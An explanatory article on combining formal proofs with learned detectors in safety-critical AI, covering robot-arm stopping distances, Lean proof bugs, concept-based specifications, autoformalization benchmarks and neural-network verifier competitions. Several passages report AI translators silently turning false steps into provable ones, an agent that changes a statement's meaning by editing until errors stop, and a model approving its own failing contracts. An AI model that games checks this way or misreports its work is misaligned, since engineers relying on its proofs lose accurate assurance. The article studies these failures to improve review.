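# Formal verification and learned concept detectors in safety-critical AI: how to choose and combine them

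## What formal verification and learned concept detectors are

Formal verification is a computer-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a stated specification in every case the proof covers. A learned concept detector is a function trained on examples. It takes raw input such as a camera image, or the internal activations of an AI model, and indicates whether some human concept is present, such as a pedestrian, a weapon, or a threat in a message. Engineers use both where a mistake by an AI system could injure someone. A proof misleads when it rests on a bad definition or a false assumption about the world, whereas a detector gets some share of its cases wrong even when it is built without mistakes.

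A robot arm in a warehouse must stop before anyone comes within one metre of it. An engineer can prove whether the arm will stop in time once a correct signal arrives, because that depends on its motors, brakes and clocks. But the system also has to detect whether a person is there, using what a sensor picks up in a cluttered room.

### Specification, proof and trusted base

A specification is an exact statement of what a system must or must not do. For the arm, it might require that the arm's speed be zero whenever a person is within one metre. Specifications are made up of predicates, which are statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "a person is within one metre" or "the arm's speed is zero".

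The proof for the arm is short enough to do by hand. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, give the stopping condition for industrial cells in which people and robots share a workspace. The distance R at which the stop signal fires has to satisfy

R ≥ v·t + w·(t + v/a) + v²/(2a) + C

where v is the arm's speed, t the reaction time of the safety system, w the person's walking speed and a the braking deceleration. The arm travels v·t before the brakes engage and v²/(2a) while they work. The person keeps walking the whole time. C is an allowance for sensor error and for a hand or foot that gets into the zone before the sensor registers it.

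Suppose the arm moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s², and the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the speed Bajrami and colleagues use. Before the arm stops, it covers 0.2 metres and the person covers 0.48. Adding an allowance of 0.1 metres makes 0.78, so to keep a full metre clear, the signal must come while the person is still 1.78 metres away. If the arm moves twice as fast, the signal must come at 2.5 metres. The result holds for every direction of approach and every speed up to the limits, whereas fifty trial walks towards the arm would cover only fifty cases. Testing remains crucial for safety-critical systems but cannot supply formal guarantees, according to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025).

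The limits come from outside the proof. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, assume that no human joint moves faster than 2 m/s. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, assume 1.6 m/s, and both papers cite the same safety standard. Raising the assumed speed from 1.6 to 2 m/s moves the warehouse arm's signal from 1.78 to 1.90 metres. Someone running at 3 m/s could get to within about 0.6 metres of the arm before it stops, even though the inequality is mathematically correct.

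A proof's trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof's guarantee to hold: the specification, the model of the machine and the world, and the proof checker. For example, slides from Lean (2026), a programming language in which people also write proofs, present a version of zlib, a common compression library, that an AI converted to Lean and proved correct. The theorem states that compressing and then decompressing any data, up to a size limit, gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a programmer had an AI agent test this code in April 2026 with fuzzers, programs that feed software malformed input until something breaks. After 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that reads archive files, which had no specification.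 The other was in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program relies on.

A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that breaks the specification. A verifier that checked only the start and end of each arm movement would be unsound, because it would approve an arm that swings through the forbidden metre in between. A sound verifier can still reject safe systems, and many often do, because they use generous overestimates of where things could be.

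In 2026, Lean accepted a few lines of nonsense as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains how. For a slice of text at an extremely distant position, the logical definition of one Lean function gives an empty string, while the compiled code gives the whole original string. Lean could therefore derive that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from a contradiction. The proof used an option that makes Lean trust its compiler as well as its kernel, the small program that checks each step. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's printout of the proof's axioms showed that the compiler was being trusted. The developers closed the issue within five days. Several independent kernels now exist, so a reader can check the same proof with a second program.

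### Concept detectors and their errors

Nobody has a formula that turns pixels into "a person is within one metre". Engineers therefore collect labelled images, train a network on them and count its mistakes on images that it has not seen. The count goes into a confusion matrix, a table of true situations against the detector's verdicts. Suppose the warehouse tests a camera on 1,000 images:

| | Detector flags a person | Detector flags nobody |
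|---|---|---|
| Person within one metre (200 images) | 196 | 4 |
| Nobody within one metre (800 images) | 24 | 776 |

The miss rate is the share of real cases that the detector fails to flag, here 4 of 200, or 2%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 24 of 800, or 3%. Overall accuracy is 97.2%, but this figure is of little use for safety because a detector that never flagged anyone would be 80% accurate on these images while missing every person. Most detectors produce a score, and the engineer picks the threshold above which it counts as a detection. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms.

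*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) reports counts of this sort. A pedestrian-detecting network was run in a driving simulator through 100 ordinary scenes and 100 hard ones with rain, fog, glare and half-hidden pedestrians. When a pedestrian was within 30 metres, the network's confidence in the detection had to stay above 0.8 for at least 90% of frames. The network failed this requirement in 31 of the hard runs, with no outward sign of trouble. A separate monitor, which software had generated from the formal requirement, caught 29 of these failures, a miss rate of 6.5%. It raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs, though 100 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%.

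Both misses occurred because the network confidently mistook a pedestrian for another object, such as a statue. The monitor's rule covered the consistency of pedestrian detections, but not mislabelled pedestrians. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a further rule, that a true pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". A simulator can check that rule because it has a record of every object in the scene. On a road, the monitor would need another detector to identify pedestrians.

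### Three architectures

When proof is used throughout, every predicate in the specification comes from a signal with an exact meaning. Factories get close to this by replacing a hard predicate, whether a person is in the zone, with an easier one, whether any object is there. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) notes that conventional safety zones treat every object inside them as human. A laser scanner can therefore do the job without recognising people, but the arm also halts for pallets, trolleys and people on their way somewhere else. Bajrami and colleagues tried to reduce these stops with a learned camera system that stayed outside the safety path. It recorded where people walked over several shifts and proposed a smaller zone, which a safety engineer then reviewed. In one cell the safety distance could shrink from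 1.744 to 1.435 metres, and productivity across the two test cells rose by 9% on average. A camera error could spoil the proposal but could not disable the scanner, and the companies would not have allowed the installation otherwise.

A learned detector can feed a decision rule. For example, a network scores each camera image, and a robot arm stops when the score passes a threshold. A filter that checks chat messages for threats works the same way. This design can handle concepts that a laser scanner can't measure, and the miss rate measured in use determines how safe it is.

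A proved core can take its input from learned detectors. In this design, a learned model may steer the arm while a proved component, called a shield, checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. In Thumm and Althoff's version, the shield adds a braking manoeuvre to the next small piece of the planned movement, then computes the regions that the arm and the person could occupy before the arm stops. The arm goes ahead only if the two regions do not overlap. Otherwise, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check. Because the arm starts at rest and always has an approved way to stop, safety carries over from each step to the next, however many there are.

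That argument depends on knowing the positions of the person's joints to within a known error. Thumm and Althoff suggest using a motion capture system for this, and the 2024 experiments used one. In 2026 Thumm and colleagues replaced it with a pair of cameras and learned networks that estimate and predict the person's pose. They bounded the chance of a dangerous failure at 9.5 in ten million per hour, with 99.999% confidence, for conditions like those of their test data, in which the person spent 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. They also assumed that exactly one person is present throughout, and left people entering and leaving to future work, so the bound does not cover "anyone", as the warehouse requirement does.

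*Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper on automated laboratories, argues for a formally proved core because proof is most worthwhile in small components with clear interfaces. Working out how the detector's error rate affects the guarantee for the whole machine is a separate problem, and it is harder than proving the core or building the detector.

### Open domains and the certainty–scope conjecture

In a fenced cell with one trained operator, a scanner and a stopping formula are enough, so the choice between these designs is mostly about cost. The choice matters far more in an open domain, such as city traffic or free conversation, where nobody can list or model all the possible situations in advance. Simple predicates no longer work as substitutes there. A car that braked for every object near its path would hardly move, and a beam sensor can't detect a threat in a sentence. *Information-Theoretic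 Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) points out that a verifier's guarantee is exact within its domain and a classifier's is approximate, and that both need validating again if the domain changes. Because an open domain keeps changing, that need recurs. Some researchers hope to extend proof to a model of the outside world, an approach called guaranteed safe AI, but others doubt that such a model is possible.

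Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, tries to turn this difficulty into a law. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale and Bologna, treats an AI system M as a function from a set of inputs I to a set of outputs O. Its certainty, C(M), is one minus the highest probability of error on any input, so a system that always fails on a single input has certainty zero however well it does elsewhere. Its scope is S(M) = K(I) + K(O), where K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the set. The conjecture is that some constant k, below 1 and the same for all systems, satisfies

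C(M) · S(M) ≤ k

for every "sufficiently expressive" system. If that is right, a system with perfect certainty has a scope of at most k, and no amount of engineering removes the last errors from a system with a wider one.

Floridi does not prove the inequality. He cites older results that suggest it, including the undecidability of program verification in general and the theorem that no learning algorithm is best at every task, but it does not follow from any of them. He guesses that it will turn out to be an "empirical regularity". He writes that a logical disproof would refute it, as would a working system that combines essentially perfect reliability with wide-ranging competence.

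Immediato (2025) disproved Floridi's formula within months, in *No Universal Hyperbola*. The proof starts from the usual prefix-free version of Kolmogorov complexity, in which every description takes at least one bit, so scope is always at least 2. Any system that is right at least half the time on its worst input then has a product of at least 1, which exceeds k. Floridi's example of a narrow system, a calculator for single digits, therefore violates the formula. For the plain version of Kolmogorov complexity, Immediato gives a counterexample, a perfect system on a finite domain whose outputs take a long description. Excluding such systems as not "sufficiently expressive", a term Floridi does not formally define, would mean that the formula no longer applies to the exact, provable systems it was meant to explain.

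The measure of scope is also impractical, because no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity in general and so an engineer cannot use the formula to compare designs. Immediato (2025) had already raised this objection in *Epistemic Trade-Off*. The measure also tracks breadth poorly. "All images of 640 by 480 pixels" takes one short line of code to describe, while a list of a thousand random telephone numbers takes thousands of bits.

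The formula has been disproved, but the everyday observation that broad systems come without proofs remains. A vast range of inputs does not itself rule out proof. The Lean theorem about compression covers every string of bytes up to the size limit, including photographs and novels. Compression has an exact standard of correctness, which is that the decompressed data must equal the original. Floridi's definition of certainty assumes such a standard, with a correct answer Spec(x) for every input x. For the camera above the robot arm, the closest thing to Spec(x) is a set of images that people have labelled by hand.

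## Turning a safety requirement into statements a machine can check

The warehouse arm's speed must be zero whenever a person is within one metre. A computer cannot evaluate that requirement directly, so an engineer first has to split it into three predicates: the arm is moving, something is within one metre, and that something is a person. The engineer also has to choose a signal to determine whether each predicate is true. Some of these signals are more trustworthy than others, which limits what anyone can prove about the arm.

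### Exact, measured and learned predicates

"The arm is moving" is an exact predicate. Encoders measure the speed of the joints finely enough for the controller to compare it with zero. Software has many exact predicates too. For example, when an AI agent requests to delete a file, the request contains the file's path, which a program can compare, character by character, with a list of protected folders. A proof can use such predicates directly.

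"Within one metre" is a measured predicate. A laser scanner returns a reading r, which differs from the true distance d by at most e, an error bound that the manufacturer specifies. Leaving braking distance aside, suppose the controller stops the arm whenever r ≤ 1 + e. Since r is never more than d + e, the arm stops whenever d ≤ 1. If e is 5 centimetres, the arm stops at readings up to 1.05 metres, so it sometimes stops for an object 1.10 metres away. Sensor error therefore causes some needless stops, but the proof holds as long as the error stays within its bound.

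"Is a person" is a learned predicate. A safety margin of the form 1 + e can absorb an error of a few centimetres, but not a network's misclassification of a crouching worker as a crate. The same problem arises with "this message is a threat" and "this request seeks help with something dangerous".

| Kind of predicate | Examples | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Joint speed, path of a file | The signal reaches the program unaltered |
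| Measured | Distance to the nearest object | The error never exceeds e |
| Learned | Person, threat, dangerous request | The detector's answer is right |

Let D be the detector's answer. The requirement is

if a person is present and d ≤ 1, then speed = 0

but what an engineer can prove about the controller is

if D = yes and r ≤ 1 + e, then speed = 0.

The proved statement guarantees the requirement only if D = yes whenever a person is present. Engineers can't prove that condition because they have no definition of a person in terms of pixels. They can only estimate from tests how often it fails, so a proof alone can't guarantee a requirement that depends on a learned predicate.

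Designers can partly choose which predicates end up in that group. The factories that stop for any object replace a learned predicate with a measured one. This substitution is harder in a chat filter. "The message contains a word on this list" can be checked exactly, but the check misses threats that avoid the listed words and may flag a crime novel that uses them.

### Specifications that contain learned concepts

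A formal specification can still include a learned predicate if a network stands in for the concept. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, take the example of a network f that steers a car from camera images and must decelerate when a stop sign appears. A stop sign is no easier to define in pixels than a person. Xie and her co-authors therefore train another network g to recognise the signs, call it a specification network, and write, for every image x:

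if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.

A solver then searches for an image on which g outputs "yes" and f does not output "decelerate". If it proves that none exists, the rule holds for every possible image. The prototype uses Marabou, an existing neural network verifier. Xie and colleagues tried the prototype on networks that classify German traffic signs and handwritten digits.

The solver proves a relation between two networks, f and g. If g misses a sign half hidden by a branch, the rule does not constrain f on that image, and the proof succeeds whether or not the car would brake. False alarms by g do less harm, since they make the rule stricter than necessary. The worst case is that f and g miss the same signs, which is likely if they were trained on the same photographs. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training g on different data, preferably with a different architecture. They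 also suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply reference networks.

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) introduces a specification language called Con-spec. Con-spec takes its concepts from CLIP, a vision-language model trained on captioned images, so it does not need a new network for each concept. CLIP turns an image or a piece of text into a vector, here a list of 512 numbers, so that the vectors for a picture and its caption point in similar directions. To define "wheels", Mangal and colleagues wrote several captions that mention wheels and averaged their vectors. The strength of "wheels" in an image is the cosine of the angle between this average and the image's vector. The basic predicate compares the strengths of two concepts, so "wheels > ears" is true of an image if "wheels" is stronger than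 "ears" in that image.

They used the language to analyse ResNet18, an image classifier, on pictures of ten classes such as trucks, cars and planes. ResNet18 has its own 512-number representation of each image, so they fitted a linear map (plus a constant) from that representation to CLIP's. A rule such as

if the classifier predicts truck, then wheels > ears

thereby becomes a statement about ResNet18's internal numbers. Both cosines divide by the length of the same image vector, so the length cancels. The classifier's final layer is linear too, which leaves only linear inequalities, and a solver took no more than a few seconds for each rule.

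Mangal and colleagues derived 522 comparisons between concepts from the dataset's annotations and tried to verify only those that held on more than 95% of the training images. They also limited where the comparisons had to hold, because verification over all possible inputs, most of which look like nothing recognizable, tended to fail without producing useful counterexamples. For trucks, they took the lowest and highest value of each of the 512 numbers among images the classifier labeled as trucks, and checked the comparisons within those ranges.

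A successful proof covers every point in the box, but a new photograph of a truck falls outside the box if any of its 512 numbers is out of range. The proof also assumes that CLIP's direction for "wheels" tracks real wheels, and that the fitted map carries ResNet18's representation over correctly. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their verification is sound only relative to this interpretation of the concepts, which they check statistically. On test images of trucks, the expected comparisons held at consistently high rates, except those involving the concept "text". The map was less dependable on some images. For example, ResNet18 misclassified one photograph of a plane as a ship, while CLIP classified it correctly. When they passed ResNet18's representation through the map, CLIP's classifier also labelled the photograph a ship, so the concept check reproduced the error of the network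 it was meant to examine.

Con-spec also has a predicate, hasCon, for stating that an image contains a concept such as "wheels". It is true when that concept is stronger in the image than every other concept on a list. One example rule requires that an image with "metallic" and "wheels" but without "ears" be classified as a truck or a car. If all three concepts are on the list, the rule applies only to images in which metallic is stronger than wheels and wheels is stronger than metallic. No such image exists, so every classifier satisfies the rule, even one that labels every image a cat. Mangal and colleagues typically compare only with concepts irrelevant to the image, which avoids the contradiction, but a reviewer who reads the rule without the definition of hasCon would not notice that the contradiction is possible.

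### How specifications go wrong

A rule whose conditions can never all be met is vacuous, and a verifier accepts it whatever the system does. Engineers increasingly use language models to translate English into formal statements, and these translations can also be vacuous. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether translations into Lean keep the meaning of the original, includes an example from the Kimina translator. The researchers changed the number 45 in a mathematical argument to 51, which made the step false. Kimina had correctly declared x a real number in the original, but it declared x a natural number in the altered version. One premise was 3ˣ = 5, which no natural number satisfies, so the premises were contradictory and the false step became provable.

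Cornish and colleagues built 12,784 such pairs of sound and spoiled steps. Eight AI systems translated both versions of each step, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If the prover can prove the translation of a spoiled step, the translator has silently corrected the step. All four models trained specifically to translate into Lean did this often, and the one that handled sound steps best did it most often on the three harder of the four datasets. General-purpose models did it much less, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the most faithful overall. A good score is still weak evidence of faithful translation, because a translator that turned every true step into "0 = 0" and every false one into "0 = 1" would score perfectly.

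Lean can check that a statement compiles, or is well formed, but not that it matches what its writer intended. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. It accepted Lean translations that compiled and that two language models each graded 9 out of 10 or higher for faithfulness. The paper tested an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and read its error messages. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements but were accepted for only 57.7%. Human reviewers examined every rejected translation and confirmed errors that account for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between the two figures.

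One of the statements was that a non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the translated conditions without containing the identity, so the translated theorem is false. One of the three human reviewers nonetheless gave the translation 10 out of 10.

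Lean's error messages were partly responsible for the gap. Across the agent's configurations, access to them raised the share of translations that compiled by 49.3 percentage points, but 22.1 of those points came from translations that failed the test of meaning. An agent that keeps editing until the errors stop can change the meaning of the statement. Runs of one or two steps gave an acceptable translation 82.9% of the time, compared with 11.5% for runs of 19 to 24 steps, though harder statements probably also take more steps.

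Newer models do far better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements in a single attempt, and GPT-5.2, grading alone, accepted 83.3% from each. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 rejections more closely, classed only 4 as translation errors, and attributed most of the others to grader error. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, and the models may have seen the textbooks in training because they are public. Textbook statements are worded far more precisely than most safety requirements.

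Software specifications are closer to what a safety engineer writes. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, checks each function against a contract. The precondition states which inputs the function must handle, and the postcondition states what it guarantees about the output. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on writing contracts for 581 programming competition problems, running each contract against more than 200 test cases on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every test on 77.8% of the problems. Two other leading models of early 2026 did so on 51.1% and 57.8%, and three open-weight models on 21.5% to 25.5%. GPT-5.3 Codex could often solve problems it failed to specify correctly. It wrote correct Python code for 153 of 187 problems for which its contract was faulty.

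A faulty contract often just omits a requirement. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for a function that should return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The contract requires the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection, so a program given [1, 2] and [3] could return [9] and still satisfy it. The study examined 7,081 machine-written contracts for which Verus had accepted the accompanying program. Only 42.3% passed three further checks without being flagged. That figure probably overstates the problem, because more than half of the flagged contracts were suspect only because a proof attempt had failed. It also reflects older models such as GPT-4o. The 23.6% that failed on test cases is a firmer figure.

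For a machine with many interacting parts, the trusted base also includes a description of how the machine behaves. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked language models to describe eleven real systems in TLA+, a language that represents a system as a set of variables and the steps that may change them. They recorded what the running software did and checked whether each description allowed the same steps. For a spinlock, a simple lock that lets one program at a time use a resource, the descriptions matched 80% to 100% of the recorded kinds of step. For Etcd's version of Raft, a protocol that keeps several servers in agreement, only Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a description that ran well enough to compare. It matched 7.69% of them, or 15.38% when an agent translated the code statement by statement.

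SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA*, a post from a professional group for operating-systems researchers, reports that the latest leading models still average only about 46% on agreement with the real system, despite near-perfect scores on syntax. They tend to write the textbook version of a protocol. Some of their descriptions include states that the real system can never reach, and others omit states that it always reaches. Missing states are worse for a safety proof because the proof doesn't cover them, whereas an extra state may produce a false warning, which takes up some of an engineer's time.

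### Checks a reviewer can make

The easiest fault to look for is a set of assumptions that cannot all be true together. A reviewer can ask for one concrete situation that satisfies every assumption, such as a person 0.8 metres from the arm, walking at 1.6 m/s, with a scanner reading of 0.83. If no such situation exists, the proof guarantees nothing about the system. A solver can do part of this work. Wang and colleagues had Verus try to prove that each precondition was always false or each postcondition always true, and found such a fault in 104 of the 7,081 contracts. The reviewer should also search the proof for steps that the verifier was told to accept without proof. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) reports Verus proofs in which such steps hid weakened specifications, and Verus still reported the code as verified.

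The specification also needs testing on cases whose answers are known. Agarwal and colleagues use four kinds of case, which they illustrate with a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, or returns −1 if the number is absent:

- a valid input, such as a sorted list with repeated numbers, which the precondition must accept
- an invalid input, such as an unsorted list, which it must reject
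- a right answer, such as −1 for an absent number, which the postcondition must accept
- a wrong answer, such as the position of a later copy, which it must reject.

For the warehouse arm, a reviewer would check that the specification forbids the arm from moving at 0.1 m/s when a person is 0.8 metres away, and that it allows full speed in an empty room. A specification that forbade all movement would pass the first check but be useless. Leaving out the cases that should be rejected can inflate the measured success rate. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex's success rate was 76.6% when they counted only the cases a contract should accept, and 57.8% when they added the cases it should reject.

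Tests still miss some faults. Wang and colleagues deliberately weakened the guarantee in 415 contracts, and their tests caught 334 of the changes. In another contract, they deleted the condition that a number N be positive. The tests missed this because every invalid input in the suite also broke some other condition, so the contract still rejected them all. Invalid inputs that each break only one condition can catch this kind of deletion.

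Handing the whole review to a language model is risky. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own contracts, it approved 49 of 191 that had failed a test. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to find where a formal mathematical statement departs from its source. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, found every defect in only 4.5% of the items that contained two or more. Human-written specifications need the same scrutiny. Wang and colleagues flagged 61 of the 762 contracts in their answer key as suspicious, and on review judged 36 of those 61 probably defective.

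A failed proof can also point to a fault in the specification. *KVerus* (2026) describes an AI tool that repeatedly failed to prove one step of a locking procedure in an operating system. The specification lacked two conditions that the step needed to be safe, and a human expert added them.

Comparing the description with the running system takes more work. Cheng and colleagues add logging to the software, run it, and replay each log through the TLA+ description to find the first step that the description does not allow. One of them took four days to add Etcd's Raft to the benchmark, and most of the effort in adding a system goes into the logging. On the warehouse arm, engineers would log scanner readings, stop signals and joint speeds over several shifts. If the proof assumes a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and the log contains one of 0.15, the replay fails there. A clean replay covers only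 what happened during those shifts, and it cannot show whether the learned predicate was correct. The log records when the detector reported a person, but someone has to watch the video to check that a person was there.

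## Proving properties of a neural network

A trained network is a long formula made of additions, multiplications and a few simple functions, so a computer can prove statements about it. The user specifies an input region (the exact set of inputs to cover) and an output condition that must hold for every input in that region. A verifier then proves the condition, finds an input that violates it (a counterexample), or stops without an answer.

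### Bounds and case splits

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of values from the layer before and passes the sum through an activation function. Most verification work deals with the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Two such neurons make a network small enough to verify by hand:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

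Suppose the input region is every x from −1 to 1, and the output condition is y ≤ 1.5. The condition is true because y is the absolute value of x, which lies between 0 and 1. A verifier can't test every x, so it passes intervals through the layers. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 1.5, because the interval calculation allows both neurons to reach 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

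Splitting on the sign of x removes the slack. If x ≥ 0, the first neuron gives x and the second gives 0, so y lies between 0 and 1. If x ≤ 0, the first gives 0 and the second gives −x, so y again lies between 0 and 1. The two cases cover the whole region, so the condition holds.

Sharper bounds can sometimes make the split unnecessary. Kwiatkowska and Zhang, in *When to Trust AI* (2023), describe a common method that encloses each ReLU between straight lines. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

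ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the example, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1. The lines give a tighter bound than intervals here because they bound both neurons in terms of the same x.

In deeper networks, the bounds usually remain somewhat loose. One neuron in Kwiatkowska and Zhang's example computes ReLU(a + b) + 3·ReLU(a − b), with a and b between −1 and 1. Its true maximum is 6, but bounding each ReLU with straight lines gives an upper bound of 7, and using intervals gives 8. When the bounds are too loose to settle whether a property holds, the verifier splits the input region, or splits on the sign of one neuron's sum, and computes new bounds for each part. This method is called branch and bound.

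Only undecided neurons, those whose sum can be positive or negative within the region, need splitting. With n undecided neurons there are up to 2ⁿ cases, which is 1,024 for ten neurons and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Splitting one neuron often decides others, so the number of cases is usually far smaller. A larger input region leaves more neurons undecided, so the same network can be easy to verify for tiny changes to an image and infeasible to verify for large ones.

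Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but every known algorithm that always finds one or proves that none exists can take exponential time. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves NP-completeness even for networks with one layer, and an expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves it for networks that use only ReLU.

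### From Reluplex to the verification competition

Before 2017, dedicated verifiers could handle networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Katz and colleagues wanted to verify a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its designers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and they worried that certified flight hardware couldn't hold it. They trained 45 networks, with 300 ReLU neurons each, to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side.

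Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, a verifier that extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex lets a neuron's value temporarily violate the ReLU formula, then repairs the violation. It splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive, only after five repairs. Often, once it had split on about a tenth of the neurons, it could use the bounds on the remaining neurons' values to determine whether each was active.

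Katz and colleagues proved for all 42 networks they tested that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, within the stated ranges of distance and speed. Proving another property, about a distant and much slower aircraft, took 4.6 days of computing for 41 networks, and the attempts on four more timed out. A third property failed on 35 of 36 networks. The counterexamples showed that the networks tended to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft was far away. On reflection, the researchers judged this acceptable, which meant the specification had been too strict.

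Verifiers can now settle all 186 ACAS Xu questions, including those that Reluplex could not. Three verifiers each did so with a limit of 116 seconds per question, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The annual competition runs every verifier on rented machines of equal cost. In 2026 its main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

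The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on seven of the benchmarks. Parameters are the numbers that a network learns in training.

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
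| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. All 18 questions about the largest network were answered, though some allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their questions open. These transformers are related to the models behind modern chatbots, but have only two or three layers and about 60% accuracy on a ten-class test. Transformers are hard to verify partly because they contain functions more complicated than ReLU.

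The 94% also depends on which questions people submitted. For several benchmarks, the people who set the questions removed those that a quick method could prove, which made the set harder. But people also design benchmarks for existing tools and must fit each one into a fixed computing budget. The figure therefore doesn't estimate the chance that a verifier would succeed on a new industrial network.

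### Verifiers that gave wrong answers

Eight of the 13 verifiers in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the judges marked wrong. Verifiers lose 150 points for each error and earn 10 for each correct answer. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, made 94 errors, nnenum made 58, and α,β-CROWN made one. Agate made 955, many of which its developer traced to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. These counts include both false proofs and counterexamples that were missing or failed the judges' check. False proofs are much more dangerous because they make a verifier unsound.

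When verifiers disagree, the judges run the network on the proposed counterexample. If no verifier finds one, a false proof earns full points. Some benchmarks therefore use questions with known answers or deliberately hidden counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN made its one error on a benchmark with hidden counterexamples. On the vision transformer benchmark, which lacked such checks, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" would probably have scored just as well. ACT may have found a better method, but its score is weak evidence of that, especially since the judges marked ten of its answers on other benchmarks as wrong.

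Some entrants did not aim for soundness on every question. SobolBox searches for the inputs most likely to break a condition and reports "proved" if it finds none that do, a method its developer describes as unsound. For large networks, NNV includes a statistical option that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Someone who receives a "verified" network should ask which method produced the result.

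A subtler problem is that many proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the same input could break a condition on one machine and satisfy it on another. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, argue that a verifier must state such limits openly. Their standard is avionics, where analysers of ordinary code account for rounding in programs of a few million lines. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that a small independent program could check, so that users would not have to trust most of the verifier.

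### Local robustness and what safety needs

Most verification questions about image classifiers concern local robustness. A network is locally robust at a labelled image if it gives the right label to every image whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most ε. With ε = 2/255, each value can change by up to two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which people can hardly see. The property matters because small changes can make a network misclassify an image. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after a single pixel is changed.

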